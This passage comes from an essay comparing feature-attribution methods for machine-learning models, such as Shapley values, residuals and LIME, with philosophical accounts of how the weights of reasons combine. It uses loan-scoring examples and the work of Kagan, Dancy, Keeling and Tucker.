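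The weights also determine how much each error counts in the fit. With ten features, a set of one or nine features has 70 times the weight of a set of five. Per set, errors therefore count most for inputs very close to the baseline or very close to the applicant, and they count equally at those two ends. LIME's weights instead fall steadily with distance from the applicant.

*Shapley Residuals* measures the misfit for each feature. On the cube of possible feature sets, every edge is a step that switches on one feature. If the only features are income and verification, and the score is 4·I·V, the income step is worth 0 from the blank application and 4 after verification. To isolate income, the method keeps these two values, sets both verification steps to 0, and finds the game whose four steps come as close as possible to these targets. That game gives 1 to income alone, −1 to verification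 alone and 2 to both. The value for both is income's Shapley value. The game's steps miss the targets by −1, 1, −1 and 1, and this list of errors is income's *Shapley residual*. Its length, the square root of the sum of squares, is 2.

If a feature contributes the same amount in every context, its residual is 0. If every residual is 0, the game is additive. A group's residual is the sum of its members' residuals, which is 0 for income and verification because their errors cancel. This means that the two features interact only with each other, so their joint effect of 4 adds to the effect of the default. With the marginal value function, the residuals measure interactions in the model, but with the conditional value function they can also come from correlations in the data, as in the model x₁ + 3x₂.

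The 2021 paper applied residuals to a small decision tree that predicts from the light level and the hour whether an office is occupied. For a particular light reading at hour 10, the tree gave a probability of 0.01, compared with an average of 0.24. The light reading alone raised the expected probability by 0.16, but when the hour was known, it lowered the probability by 0.24. The Shapley value averages these effects to −0.04, which makes the light level look unimportant. Its large residual shows that the small value comes from two substantial effects in opposite directions.

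A large residual is a useful warning, but its length doesn't identify the kind of interaction. Each document's residual has length ½ under both AND and OR, and 1 under XOR. The individual errors distinguish AND from OR because they have opposite signs, but the list of errors more than doubles in length with each added feature. Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at 20 to 30 features. They also say nobody has yet tested whether residuals help people make better decisions about models.

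A rougher check works for larger models. Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model on the same data. If it easily matches the original model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, they regard Shapley values as generally trustworthy in that case. Reproducing the predictions is a much stronger test, because two models can be equally accurate while disagreeing about individual applicants, and the additive model's accuracy doesn't show how the original model reached its answers.

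### Additive on which scale?

A model can be additive on one scale but not on another. A logistic regression adds up its inputs to get the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose the log-odds that an applicant will repay start at −4, and each of two features adds 2. The features don't interact on this scale. But the probability of repayment is 1.8% with neither feature, 11.9% with either one and 50% with both. Adding either feature first raises the probability by about 10 percentage points, and adding the other then raises it by about 38, so the features have an interaction of 28 points on the probability scale.

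Logarithms turn products of positive numbers into sums. Suppose a score starts at 1, a good income multiplies it by 4, and a long credit history multiplies it by 2. The four possible scores are 1, 2, 4 and 8. On the original scale, the attributions are 4.5 for income and 2.5 for history. In base-2 logarithms they are 2 and 1, and each factor adds that amount whether or not the other is present.

When no rescaling can remove an interaction, even the sign of an attribution can depend on the scale. Suppose a high credit limit raises a model's predicted chance of repayment from 50% to 70% for an applicant without a default, but lowers it from 10% to 2% for an applicant with one. For an applicant with both a high limit and a default, the credit limit's attribution in probabilities is ½·(20 − 8) = +6 percentage points, which counts in her favour. In log-odds, the two steps are about +0.85 and −1.69,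 so the attribution is −0.42 and counts against her. Approving everyone above 50% is the same as approving everyone with log-odds above 0, so we can't tell from the lender's decisions which sign is correct.

She proposes learning the scale from the data. The method, called sparse isotonic Shapley regression, looks for an increasing transformation T and feature scores βᵢ such that

T(v(S)) ≈ Σ T(βᵢ)

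with the sum running over the features in S and the payoffs measured from a baseline of 0. "Isotonic" refers to the requirement that T preserve the order of the payoffs, and "sparse" to a limit on how many features can have nonzero scores. A computer alternates between adjusting T and adjusting the scores to reduce the same weighted squared error that Shapley values minimise. In the example with income and credit history, the payoffs above the baseline are 3, 1 and 7. The transformation log(1 + v) makes them additive, since (1 + 3)(1 + 1) − 1 = 7.

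An increasing transformation can also approximate the rule of the lender who counts only an applicant's strongest point. With T(v) = v¹⁰, an income worth 4 and savings worth 3 combine to (4¹⁰ + 3¹⁰)^(1/10), or about 4.02. She tested a similar rule with 20 simulated features, and the recovered scores correlated almost perfectly with the transformed true ones.

She also examined models fitted to real data, this time explaining their overall performance instead of single decisions. In a model of Boston house prices, replacing the usual error measure with one that penalises large errors less changed the ordinary Shapley values considerably. Distance to employment centres went from a minor feature to a leading one, and the values of several other features became negative. The new method gave nearly the same importances under both measures. Data on bank credit and diabetes produced similar contrasts.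 These results show how much ordinary Shapley values depend on the scale. They are weaker evidence that the new importances are correct, because each pair of payoffs was one quantity and an increasing function of it. The method can absorb that function into T, so its transformed importances should agree by design, apart from numerical error.

According to She, apparent non-additivity often comes from a distorted payoff scale and not from genuine interactions in the model. This is true of the logistic regression but can't be true of the loan. Neither income nor verification alone changes the blank application's score of 0, so if contributions were additive on some increasing scale, each would contribute 0. Together they would also contribute 0, but they raise the score to 4. The high credit limit raises the chance of repayment in one context and lowers it in another, and an increasing transformation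 can't reverse the direction of either change. Interactions like these, which include many cases where one fact enables or defeats another, are in the model whichever increasing scale is used.

### Dividing credit

A defender of Shapley values could reply that they divide the credit for a result, as Shapley intended, and were never meant as weights. If two partners earn 1 together, an equal split seems fair whether each was indispensable or each could have earned the whole amount alone. On this view, the identical attributions for AND and OR are not a flaw.

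Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, accept part of this reply. For the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), they grant that attributions of 1 to each feature make sense as contributions to the change in the prediction. But they deny that these attributions reflect how the model behaves, since changing x₂ or x₃ has twice the effect of changing x₁. The attributions divide up the change in the prediction correctly, but someone who uses them to predict the effect of changing a feature will be wrong about x₂ and x₃.

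The reply fits less well with what people have claimed for these methods. Lundberg and Lee present SHAP as "a unified measure of feature importance" and say that understanding predictions gives insight into how to improve a model, which goes beyond dividing up a result after the fact. Users go further still. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which many data scientists used a SHAP analysis to decide whether a model was ready to deploy, even though they had no accurate idea of what the analysis represents.

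Kumar and colleagues offer a more careful reading, in which the attributions together explain why the model gave this output rather than its average output. This fits the idea of credit well, but it limits what the attributions can be used for. The average can be an output that nobody receives, such as 0.3 for an alarm that outputs 1 for 30% of applicants and 0 for the rest. In the admissions example, the rejected woman's score equals the average, so there is no difference to explain and the attributions of zero are correct. But someone investigating discrimination needs to know how the university would have treated a man with the same application, and a division of credit doesn't contain that information.

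Sivill and Flach's method searches for groups of features that the model combines non-additively and gives each group a single number, instead of dividing credit between the features in it. In the loan example, income and verification would together get 4 and the default would get −2, which matches the formula. This removes the arbitrary split, but it doesn't describe how the features within a group combine. The payslip and the tax return would together get 1 for each lender, although only one lender would have accepted the payslip alone.

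## When do philosophers think that the weights of reasons add up?

In the loan example, the formula determines how income and verification combine. Philosophers have no such formula for reasons, so they have to work out how reasons combine from judgements about what people ought to do in particular cases. Some conclude that the weights of reasons add up as long as we identify the reasons correctly. Others think that a reason's weight depends on what accompanies it, or that no general rule describes how reasons combine.

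### The balance scale

Philosophers usually picture reasons as weights on a pair of scales, with reasons for an act in one pan and reasons against it in the other. What one ought to do depends on which pan is heavier. *The Particular and the General* (Berker 2007) illustrates this with a simple kind of utilitarianism. Each pleasure that an act would cause is a reason for it, each pain is a reason against it, and each reason's weight is proportional to the amount of pleasure or pain. The right act is the one with the highest total of pleasure minus pain.

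W. D. Ross's 1930 theory is less rigid. Ross listed seven kinds of duty, including duties to keep promises and to improve oneself, which can conflict in a single case. He held that the right act is the one whose rightness in some respects most outweighs its wrongness in others, and Berker reads this as meaning that Ross, too, would add and subtract weights. But Ross denied that any general rule fixes how much each duty weighs. On Berker's reading, the same kind of promise can weigh more in one situation than in another, and it takes judgement to tell how much it weighs.

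Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, states a stricter version, the *additive model of reasons*. One ought to do something if and only if the total weight of the reasons for it exceeds the total weight of the reasons against it. ("Ought" here only means that one may do it.) The model also requires reasons to be *separable*, which means that whether a fact is a reason, and how much it weighs, don't depend on which other reasons are present. Much of the debate is about whether someone can hold that weights add without also holding that they are independent. John Broome, who speaks of "weighing explanations" of what people ought to do, keeps the analogy with scales but doubts that reasons have weights as precise as numbers.

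### Arguments from paired cases

The additive model would justify a common way of arguing in ethics. To find out whether a factor matters, a philosopher compares two cases that differ only in that factor. Suppose Ann has promised to help a friend move house, while Ben is in the same position but has made no promise. If Ann ought to help and Ben needn't, the promise matters. This comparison alone doesn't show that a promise makes the same difference in every case, but that would follow if the additive model were true.

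Shelly Kagan called this kind of inference "the additive fallacy" in a 1988 paper of that name. The inference works if the promise contributes a fixed weight w and everything else contributes a separate amount r. One total is then w + r and the other is r, so the difference is w whatever r is. If the factors combine in some other way, r doesn't cancel out. In the loan example, someone who compared only applicants with unverified incomes would conclude that income never matters. Similarly, Ann's case might not differ from Ben's if her friend had got the promise by threatening her, but that wouldn't show that promises are worthless.

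Kagan argued that the function from the relevant factors to the verdict isn't additive. Berker reports that Kagan also concluded that, without the additive assumption, it seems out of place to speak of the "contribution" that an individual factor makes.

G. E. Moore already questioned addition for values in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He called something an *organic unity* if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. In his view, a beautiful object that nobody sees and mere consciousness each have little value, but the conscious enjoyment of beauty is one of the greatest goods. Moore thought the parts keep their own values inside the whole, and the additional value belongs to the combination, much as a Harsanyi dividend belongs to a set of features and not to any one of them.

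### Dancy's holism

Moore held that the parts of a whole keep their values, but that the value of the whole need not be their sum. Jonathan Dancy denies both that reasons have fixed weights and that their weights add up. According to his *holism*, set out in *Ethics without Principles* (2004), a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason, or the opposite reason, in another. The pleasure that an act would bring is usually a reason to do it, but if Jim tortures a cat for fun, his pleasure seems to count against what he does. If I borrowed a book from you, that is usually a reason to return it to you, but perhaps not if you stole it. Dancy objects to the "kitchen scale" model, on which a consideration keeps its weight whatever else is present, as a kilogram of butter does.

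Opponents of holism can reply that we have misidentified the reason. They might say that the reason for an act is harmless pleasure, which has the same weight everywhere. Dancy finds this reply needlessly complicated, but *The Composition of Reasons* (Brown 2013) defends it with an observation about language. People often ascribe something to a part when it is true only of the whole, as when they call a suitcase too heavy for the plane although the empty suitcase is light. They may likewise call pleasure a reason when the reason is a more complex property that includes pleasure. Our intuitions about Jim and the cat are therefore weaker evidence for holism than they seem.

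How much holism someone claims also matters. Berker points out that nearly everyone can accept that some facts are reasons only in certain contexts. Being told by Tyler to do something is a reason to do it if he is the captain of a plane making an emergency landing and you are his co-pilot, but not in most other situations. Dancy usually claims that every reason behaves like this, which a handful of examples can't establish. The modest version is enough to make Kagan's point, however, because it allows a factor to matter in one situation and not in another.

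Dancy also claims that the reasons present in a case need not combine by simple addition. Berker points out that holism makes this claim very hard to support with examples. To show that reasons don't add, one would have to change one reason, hold the others constant and find that the total changes by the wrong amount. But if holism is true, changing one reason may alter the weights of the others. Any surprising total could then mean either that the weights didn't add up or that they changed and then added up.

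### A dilemma about AND and OR

Keeling argues against the additive model without measuring weights, by asking whether any weights could produce certain patterns of verdicts. In a *disjunctive* case, one ought to act if at least one of two facts holds. A parent should believe that a teenage son smoked marijuana at a party if he smells of it or is visibly high. In a *conjunctive* case, one ought to act only if both facts hold. Someone meeting a secret agent in a pub knows that the agent will wear a grey trench coat and a particular badge. They should believe that a woman there is the agent only if she is wearing both.

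These are the patterns of the lender who accepts either a payslip or a tax return and the lender who requires both documents. Keeling gives each fact the value 1 if it holds and −1 if it doesn't, on the assumption that a missing reason for an act counts equally against it. With weights w₁ and w₂, the four possible situations are:

| Which facts hold | Total weight | Disjunctive case | Conjunctive case |
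|---|---|---|---|
| Both | w₁ + w₂ | ought | ought |
| First only | w₁ − w₂ | ought | ought not |
| Second only | w₂ − w₁ | ought | ought not |
| Neither | −w₁ − w₂ | ought not | ought not |

The totals in the two middle rows are equal and opposite, so if one is positive, the other is negative. But the disjunctive case requires "ought" in both rows, and the conjunctive case requires "ought not" in both. The model can give both rows the same verdict only if w₁ = w₂, which makes both totals 0. The verdict then depends on how the model handles ties. If a tie is enough to justify acting, the model gets the disjunctive case right and the conjunctive case wrong. If the reasons for acting must be strictly weightier, the results are reversed. No rule for ties gives the right answer in both cases, and Keeling concludes that we should reject the model.

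Making the weights imprecise doesn't help. Suppose each weight is a range of numbers. If one ought to act only when every choice of numbers from the ranges favours acting, the model can represent conjunctive cases but not disjunctive ones. If a single favourable choice is enough, the reverse is true.

Keeling borrows a related result from machine learning, that a weighted sum with a threshold can't represent XOR. For this he cites Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* and a 1991 textbook on neural computation by Hertz, Krogh and Palmer. If the four situations are the corners of a square, the threshold is a straight line across it, and no straight line separates the two corners where exactly one fact holds from the other two. In Keeling's example, two villains plan to flip switches in different cities, and a bomb will go off if exactly one of them succeeds. We ought to panic if just one villain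 gets past the guards. He doesn't rest his case on this example, because a defender can say that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will explode, and that the villains' movements matter only because they determine whether it will.

A straight line can separate the verdicts in both AND and OR if it can be placed anywhere, so the textbook result doesn't support the dilemma itself. The problem comes from fixing the threshold at zero, which forces the line through the centre of the square. Keeling considers adding a constant to the total so that the line can move, but objects that nothing in our experience of deliberating corresponds to the constant. The constant would also have to be negative for AND and positive for OR, and the facts don't always determine which to use. For example, a witness might have to say whether she saw both of two defendants enter a bank, or whether she saw at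 least one of them. The same two facts bear on her answer either way.

In many decisions, an ordinary reason acts as the constant in the additive model. *"Adding Up" Reasons* (Nair 2021) gives an example in which a film and a restaurant on the other side of a bridge are each a reason to cross, and a $25 toll is a reason not to. Suppose that the film and the restaurant each weigh 15, a missing attraction weighs 0, and the toll weighs 25. Neither attraction alone justifies the toll, but together they do, because 30 is more than 25. If the toll weighed 10, either would be enough. The additive model can represent both cases.

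Keeling's proof excludes cases like this by requiring any other considerations to balance exactly, and he sees no reason to think that they favour one side in his own examples. But it is doubtful that they balance in the pub example. If nothing counted against believing that the woman is the agent, a grey trench coat would be enough to justify the belief, and it isn't enough because most women in grey trench coats are not secret agents.

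He also considers only two of the ways a missing fact can count, either as much against the act as its presence would count for it, or not at all. In one of his conjunctive cases, a witness ought to confirm an accusation only if doing so would be both honest and just. A lie might well count more against testifying than honesty counts for it. If honesty and justice each count 1 when present and −2 when absent, the total is 2 with both, −1 with only one and −4 with neither, which is the conjunctive pattern. If they each count 2 when present and −1 when absent, the totals are 4, 1 and −2, which is the disjunctive pattern. In both versions the total is still a sum of terms that each depend on one fact.

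The dilemma is therefore a more serious problem for fixed weights than for addition in general, which it doesn't refute. In another of Keeling's cases, a student learns that a mix-up over names has given him a friend's high mark, and the friend is now in tears over the low one. Honesty and justice each seem enough on their own to require telling the friend. If their presence and absence had the same weights here as in court, and no other considerations mattered, the verdicts on the two cases would be inconsistent.

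Verdicts alone don't always show whether reasons interact. A lender who gives one point for each of two documents and requires more than 1.5 points will make the same decisions as one who multiplies the two scores, since both lend only to applicants with both documents.

### When reasons accrue and when they overlap

Philosophers use the word *accrual* for the combined force of several reasons for the same conclusion. Nair divides the problem of accrual into two parts. The first is to explain what the strength of a reason is and whether numbers can represent it. The second is to explain why reasons add up in some cases but not in others.

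A small change to the bridge example shows why the second task is difficult. If the restaurant's only seating is at the same time as the film, nobody can enjoy both. Each is still a reason to cross, but the two together are no stronger than one. Reasons can also overlap in content. A treatment that will prolong a patient's life by at least two years will also prolong it by at least one. Both facts are reasons to accept the treatment, but adding their weights would count the first year twice.

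Two reasons for a belief can even cancel each other out. In one of Nair's cases, John and Bill dislike each other and rarely attend the same party. Learning that John will be at this one is a reason to believe that exactly one of them will come, and so is learning that Bill will be there. Learning both facts rules out that exactly one will come. If there is a 20% chance that only John comes, a 20% chance that only Bill comes, and a 1% chance that both come, then the probability that exactly one comes starts at 40%, rises to about 95% when we learn that either man will be there, and falls to 0 when we learn that both will. This is XOR again, and here it is hard to claim that we have misidentified the reasons, since they are the available evidence.

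For this reason Nair turns to confirmation theory, which uses probability to study how evidence supports hypotheses and can state a condition under which evidence adds up. Suppose you have no idea whether a certain bird is black or white. You remember seeing in a documentary that it is white, which makes white three times as likely as black. You also remember reading this in a travel guide, which is equally strong evidence. A friend remembers from a textbook that the bird is black, which favours black by four to one. If errors in the three sources are independent, the ratios multiply, so white is favoured by 3 × 3 ÷ 4, or 2.25 to one. The logarithms of the ratios add, like weights on a scale. But if the travel guide copied the documentary, it adds nothing, and black is favoured by four to three.

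Nair argues that theories that explain reasons in terms of something else, such as value, can use these tools for both parts of the problem. Theories that treat reasons as basic face more obstacles, especially with reasons for action, which differ in structure from probabilities. They also have to assume that numbers can represent the strengths of reasons, whereas the other theories can derive this.

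### Weights that vary but still add up

Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, accepts holism but keeps the balance-scale model of weighing reasons. He points out that physical weight also depends on context. His three children weigh less in space than at home, yet in either place their combined weight is the sum of their individual weights there. In his model, only a reason's *embedded weight* goes on the scale. This is the weight it has in a particular case, after the context has strengthened, weakened or disabled it, as opposed to its *default weight*, which it has apart from any context.

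Tucker also restricts which weights can be added together. The total physical weight of a phone and its processor isn't the sum of their weights, because the processor is part of the phone. Similarly, the fact that a shot would cause pain and the fact that it would cause severe pain are both reasons not to fire, but the second already includes the first. Other reasons are derivative. Heat and rain might each be a reason not to go for a run, although running in both is less unpleasant than running in either alone. If the basic reason is the misery of the run, heat and rain matter only through their effect on it, and their separate weights need not add up. Tucker's principle is that the total weight for an act is the sum of the embedded weights of the basic reasons for it, without counting anything twice.

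One kind of case still looks like a counterexample. For example, an act that would benefit only Bert might have 10 units of weight in its favour, and so might an act that would benefit only Ernie by the same amount. An act that would benefit both might have only 18, because each further benefit matters a little less. The two benefits are basic and don't overlap, but their separate weights add up to 20. Tucker answers that each benefit reduces the other's weight, so when they occur together they weigh 9 each and add up to 18.

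This move is available whatever the total. Tucker discusses Dalia Drai's objection that a holist who is free to adjust the weights can escape every counterexample. He replies that we should infer weights from many cases together, much as physicists infer the behaviour of electrons that they can't observe directly. If one fact weakens another in one case, it should do so across a wide range of similar cases. For example, if each additional beneficiary took one unit from the weight of every benefit, three benefits would total 3 × 8 = 24 and four would total 4 × 7 = 28. We could then compare these totals with our judgements about larger groups.

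Evidence about whether a consideration is a separate reason or amplifies another can also come from how a person would think, rather than from the total weight. Tucker considers a man who can save either his wife or two strangers, and who is permitted to save his wife. The marriage could be a separate reason to save her, or it could increase the weight of her wellbeing. If it were a separate reason, a man who responded perfectly to his reasons would have two aims, to save her and to save the marriage. Tucker finds that comically unlike how a husband would think, and infers that the marriage amplifies a single reason, though not everyone will share his intuition.

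### What fixes the weight of a single reason?

There are two obvious ways to measure what one part contributes to a whole. Brown compares them to two ways of weighing a bicycle's handlebar: weighing it alone, or weighing the bicycle with and without it and subtracting. For reasons, the isolation test measures how much a reason would weigh if it were the only one, and the removal test measures how much the total would change without it. The two tests give the same result for a handlebar but not for Bert's benefit, which weighs 10 alone but lowers the total by 8, from 18 to 10, when removed.

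Brown proves that weights which always add up pass either both of these tests or neither. Suppose that the weights of two reasons always add up to their total T, and that both weights pass the removal test. Let a and b be the reasons' weights in isolation. Removing the first reason leaves b, so its weight in the case is T − b. Likewise, the weight of the second is T − a. Adding the two gives T = 2T − a − b, so T = a + b. The isolation test gives the same result immediately. Anyone who accepts addition within a case and either test must therefore accept that reasons have the same weights together as they have alone.

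Brown thinks this stronger view leads to absurdity. If the only relevant properties of a drink are whether it contains coffee, whisky or milk, the view implies that milk must either improve both coffee and whisky or improve neither. Yet it isn't irrational to like milk in coffee and not in whisky. One could reply that these aren't the right properties, but Brown would rather not adopt a rule about structure that determines what can count as a reason.

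Brown instead starts with the whole rather than its parts. Several reasons together form a larger reason with its own strength, and what one ought to do depends only on the strength of the largest reason for each option, the one that includes all the others. Two people who agree about those overall strengths will agree about every decision, even if they divide the strengths among the parts differently. Brown sees no point in a theory that forces them to choose between such divisions. We can still talk about a reason's weight in isolation or about the difference it makes, provided we don't assume the two are equal.

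Berker raises the same question about Dancy's view. A holist can't define a reason by either test, because both measure it in a different context from the one where it occurs. Dancy would say instead that a reason for an act is something that counts in favour of it. Berker replies that this makes sense only if reasons for an act always raise the total and reasons against it always lower it. If the total were r₁² + r₂, for example, a reason against the act with r₁ = −3 would add 9 in its favour. This requirement is weaker than addition, but Dancy denies that any finite formula describes how reasons combine, so Berker doubts that Dancy could know that reasons meet it.

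Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, answers that Dancy doesn't need to know the whole rule. It may be enough that each reason counts in the right direction in the cases he has actually examined. But Dancy also claims that a further reason on one side can weaken that side. Lechler explains how it could, using the example of a bar with live music. The musicians are bad, which is a reason not to go. Then we learn that they play folk music, which we don't much like, but we mind bad playing less in folk than in other music. Suppose the bad playing weighed −6 at first. The folk music adds −1 of its own but reduces the −6 to −3, so the total rises from −6 to −4. The folk music counts against going, as Berker requires, and it improves the overall case for going only by weakening another reason.

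This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence, but it works only if we can separate a fact's own weight from its effect on the weights of other facts. The total would also be −4 if the folk music weighed 0 and the bad playing −4. We accept Lechler's division because we know independently that we don't much like folk music.

Whether weights depend on context is therefore a separate question from whether they add up within a case. Tucker answers yes to both, while Moore accepted fixed values that don't add up. A feature attribution for a single decision can give the same income 2 for one applicant and 0 for another, but each applicant's attributions have to add up. For Bert and Ernie, with no benefits as the baseline, Shapley's rule gives Tucker's numbers, 9 and 9, because each benefit adds 10 when it comes first and 8 when it comes second, and the rule averages the two.

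The claim that case-relative weights add up has no content without some further constraint. With n reasons in a case, one can choose n − 1 weights freely and set the last to make the sum correct, even for XOR or any other pattern. Shapley values do have content, because a rule determines them without reference to what would make the total correct in a given case. But the rule averages differences between totals, and with two features these differences are the results of the isolation and removal tests. The successful applicant's income gets an attribution of 2, which is halfway between the two test results and matches neither.

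## Can a weighted sum show that one consideration defeats or enables another?

A weighted sum can show that a fact raised or lowered the score, but not how. In the loan example, the +2 for verification could mean either that verification is a second reason to lend or that it is a condition that lets income count. Philosophers have names for several such indirect roles. Each can be represented by a small formula, so we can calculate how attribution methods score them.

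### Rebutting, undercutting and other roles

The epistemologist John Pollock distinguished two ways in which new information can defeat a reason for a belief. Suppose a wall looks red to you, which is a reason to believe that it is red. If the owner tells you that it is white, you have a reason to believe that it isn't red. This is a *rebutting defeater*, and whether it outweighs the wall's appearance depends on how much you trust the owner compared with your eyes. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on the wall, you have an *undercutting defeater*. The wall's appearance is no longer much evidence of its colour, but the lamp gives you no reason to think the wall isn't red, since red walls also look red under red light.

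Dancy makes similar distinctions about reasons for action. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a handout for a philosophy seminar, defines a *favourer* as a fact that is a reason for doing something. An enabler makes another fact a reason, and a disabler stops another fact from being one, as Pollock's lamp does. An *intensifier* strengthens the reason that another fact provides, and an *attenuator* weakens it. For example, the fact that a woman is in trouble and needs help is a reason for me to help her. The fact that nobody else is around is not a reason by itself, but it strengthens my reason to help. The fact that the trouble is all her own fault may weaken that reason.

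The handout adds *flippers*, which turn a reason for something into a reason against it. If you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the fact that something looks red is a reason to believe it isn't red. The roles can also apply to each other, so there are enablers of enablers, disablers of enablers, attenuators of intensifiers and so on.

Opponents of holism could avoid most of these roles by building the conditions into the reason, as they do with harmless pleasure. For the loan, this would mean merging two columns into one, "verified good income". Dancy objects that we would keep adding conditions to each reason until it included almost everything about the action. According to the handout, though, it is hard to think of more than three or four conditions for any of his examples. That may be true of promises and borrowed books, but someone studying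 a trained model with hundreds of columns can't assume there are so few conditions, and has to find out which columns to merge.

Vorobej (2012), in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*, keeps Dancy's examples but reduces the number of roles. He says that one premise *supplements* another if it is irrelevant to the conclusion on its own, the other is relevant on its own, and the two together provide a stronger reason than the relevant premise alone. If they provide a weaker reason, the supplementation is negative. Intensifiers and attenuators fit these definitions as they stand.

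It is harder to show that enablers are supplements too. Dancy says that if I were unable to do what I promised, the promise would give me no reason to do it. Vorobej points out that if we merely leave my ability out of the argument, the promise is still a reason. The reason disappears only if I am in fact unable. Mentioning my ability therefore strengthens the argument by ruling out one way it could fail, which makes the enabler a supplement.

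The same ambiguity arises for attributions, because a feature's absence can mean that it is false or that its value is unknown. In the blank application, verification is false. A good income alone is then worth 0, so it isn't relevant on its own, and verification doesn't meet the definition of a supplement. If leaving verification out instead means that its value is unknown, and half of all applicants pass the check, a good income alone is worth 4·½ = 2 on average. Verification alone is still worth 0, and the two together are worth 4. Verification is now a supplement, and the attributions change from 2 each to 3 for income and 1 for verification. Verification has changed from an enabler to an intensifier, as Vorobej's proposal implies, although the model is the same.

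Vorobej is less convincing when he says that if I made a promise under duress, it must be false that I ought to do what I promised. If someone threatens me into promising to repay money that I already owe, I still ought to repay it. Duress removes the reason the promise would have given me but doesn't affect my other reasons. Anyone who counts duress as a reason against repaying the money mistakes an undercutting defeater for a rebutting one, and feature attributions make the same mistake possible.

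### What each role does to the attributions

In the formulas below, A is a fact such as a promise or someone's need for help, and B is a second fact whose role varies. Both are 1 in the case to be explained and 0 in the baseline. Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same attributions for all six formulas, because each formula is linear in A and in B separately.

| Role of B | Score | A alone | B alone | Both | Attributions: A, B |
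|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting defeater | 4·A − 3·B | 4 | −3 | 1 | 4, −3 |
| Enabler | 4·A·B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2, 2 |
| Disabler | 4·A·(1 − B) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2, −2 |
| Intensifier | 3·A·(1 + B) | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4.5, 1.5 |
| Attenuator | 4·A·(1 − B/2) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3, −1 |
| Flipper | 2·A − 5·A·B | 2 | 0 | −3 | −0.5, −2.5 |

B changes the score by itself only when it is a rebutting defeater, but it gets a nonzero attribution in every row because it receives half of any effect that the two facts have only in combination. This is a defensible way to divide credit, but it misleads anyone who reads B's attribution as B's own weight. The disabler's attributions match those of the additive model 2·A − 2·B, in which a promise made under duress is still a reason to act and duress is an equally strong reason not to. The intensifier's attributions match those of 4.5·A + 1.5·B, which would give me a reason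 to help someone because nobody else was around, even if she didn't need help.

Flippers, which are considerations that reverse the effect of another, cause the most confusion. Suppose an act gives someone pleasure, and the pleasure comes from hurting an animal. Pleasure raises the score by 2 in innocent cases, but cruelty reduces that effect by 5, so pleasure lowers the score by 3 in cruel cases. Its attribution of −0.5 is the average of the two effects. If cruelty reduced the effect by 4 instead, the attribution would be 0 and pleasure would look irrelevant, although it would lower the score by 2 in cruel cases. If the reduction were 3, the attribution would be +0.5, even though removing the pleasure in a cruel case would raise the score.

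For most of these roles, the scores in the middle columns contain the information that the attributions lose. A disabler, for example, has no effect alone but cancels the effect that A has alone. The enabler is different, because 4·A·B stays the same if A and B trade places. No method that uses only the scores could therefore identify income as the reason and verification as the condition. The loan officer distinguishes them because she wants to know whether the applicant can repay. Income bears directly on that, while she uses the check only to decide whether to believe the application.

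Undercutting becomes harder to recognise when three features are involved. Let F be 1 if the lender later discovers that the applicant forged the documents, and let the score be

f = 4·I·V·(1 − F).

In Dancy's terms, the forgery disables an enabler, since it deprives the check of its value. An applicant with all three features scores 0. Income and verification have a joint dividend of 4, and all three features together have one of −4. Income and verification therefore each get an attribution of 4/2 − 4/3 = ⅔, and the forgery gets −4/3. The additive model ⅔·I + ⅔·V − (4/3)·F has the same attributions. But if the applicant had not claimed a good income, the first model's score would still be 0, because the forgery had already made the claim worthless, while the additive model's score would fall to −⅔.

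Another lender treats forgery as a rebutting defeater, with the formula 4·I·V − 4·F. The same applicant again scores 0, and the attributions are 2, 2 and −4. These are three times as large as the first lender's but in the same proportions, so two bar charts that each scaled their longest bar to the same length would look identical. The proportions must match whenever the total is 0 and a method gives income and verification equal shares, because forgery must then get minus twice the share of each.

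The two lenders nevertheless make different decisions. Suppose both add 3 points for large savings, and someone with large savings but not a good income submits forged documents. The first lender ignores the documents and approves the loan with a score of 3, while the second refuses it with a score of −1.

LIME can distinguish the two lenders if the user chooses a very narrow width. Its coefficients are then close to the amounts by which the score would fall without each feature. These amounts are 0, 0 and −4 for the lender who disregards forged documents, and 4, 4 and −4 for the one who penalises forgery. A user could correctly infer from the two zeros that income and verification have stopped mattering to the first lender. But the same coefficients would fit a lender who starts everyone at 4 points, deducts 4 for forgery and never looks at income.

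### Labels for how a feature acts

Since the averaging hides these differences, one remedy is to report a feature's effect alone and its effect in context separately. Oh does this with four runs of the model. Two of them use the actual case, first as it is and then with the feature's value replaced by the value from a past case. The other two use the past case, with and without the feature's actual value. The *in-context effect* is the difference between the first two outputs, and the *standalone effect* is the difference between the other two. The same four outputs also show how much the remaining features change the output when they replace those of the past case without this feature. Oh averages these effects over 100 or 200 past cases and assigns one of six labels:

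| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Inactive | Both effects are negligible |
| Standalone | The two effects are about the same |
| Reversed | The two effects have opposite signs |
| Amplified | The effect is stronger in context |
| Redundant | The effect is weaker in context, and the remaining features alone reproduce at least half of what it lost |
| Gated | The effect is weaker in context, and the remaining features don't make up for it |

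We can apply these labels to the six formulas, with the baseline as the only past case. Fact A is "standalone" beside a rebutting defeater, "gated" by a disabler or an attenuator, "amplified" by an intensifier and "reversed" by a flipper. This clearly improves on the attributions. However, B is labelled "amplified" in all five rows where its role is indirect, because it has no effect alone but has one in context. The labels describe how other features affect a feature, not how it affects them. They also don't distinguish an enabler from the reason it enables, since both are "amplified".

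Oh's main example shows why it isn't enough to report the strength of an interaction. Suppose two features are each high in half of all inputs, and a model always outputs 0 or 1. In the first case, the model outputs 1 if either feature is high, and both features are high. The expected output is 0.75 when neither value is known and 1 when one or both are, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. In the second case, the model outputs 1 only if both features are high, but only the first is. The expected output is 0.25 when neither value is known, 0.5 when only the first is known, and 0 once the second is known, so the interaction is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. The interactions are equal, even though the first feature is redundant in the first case and blocked by an unmet condition in the second.

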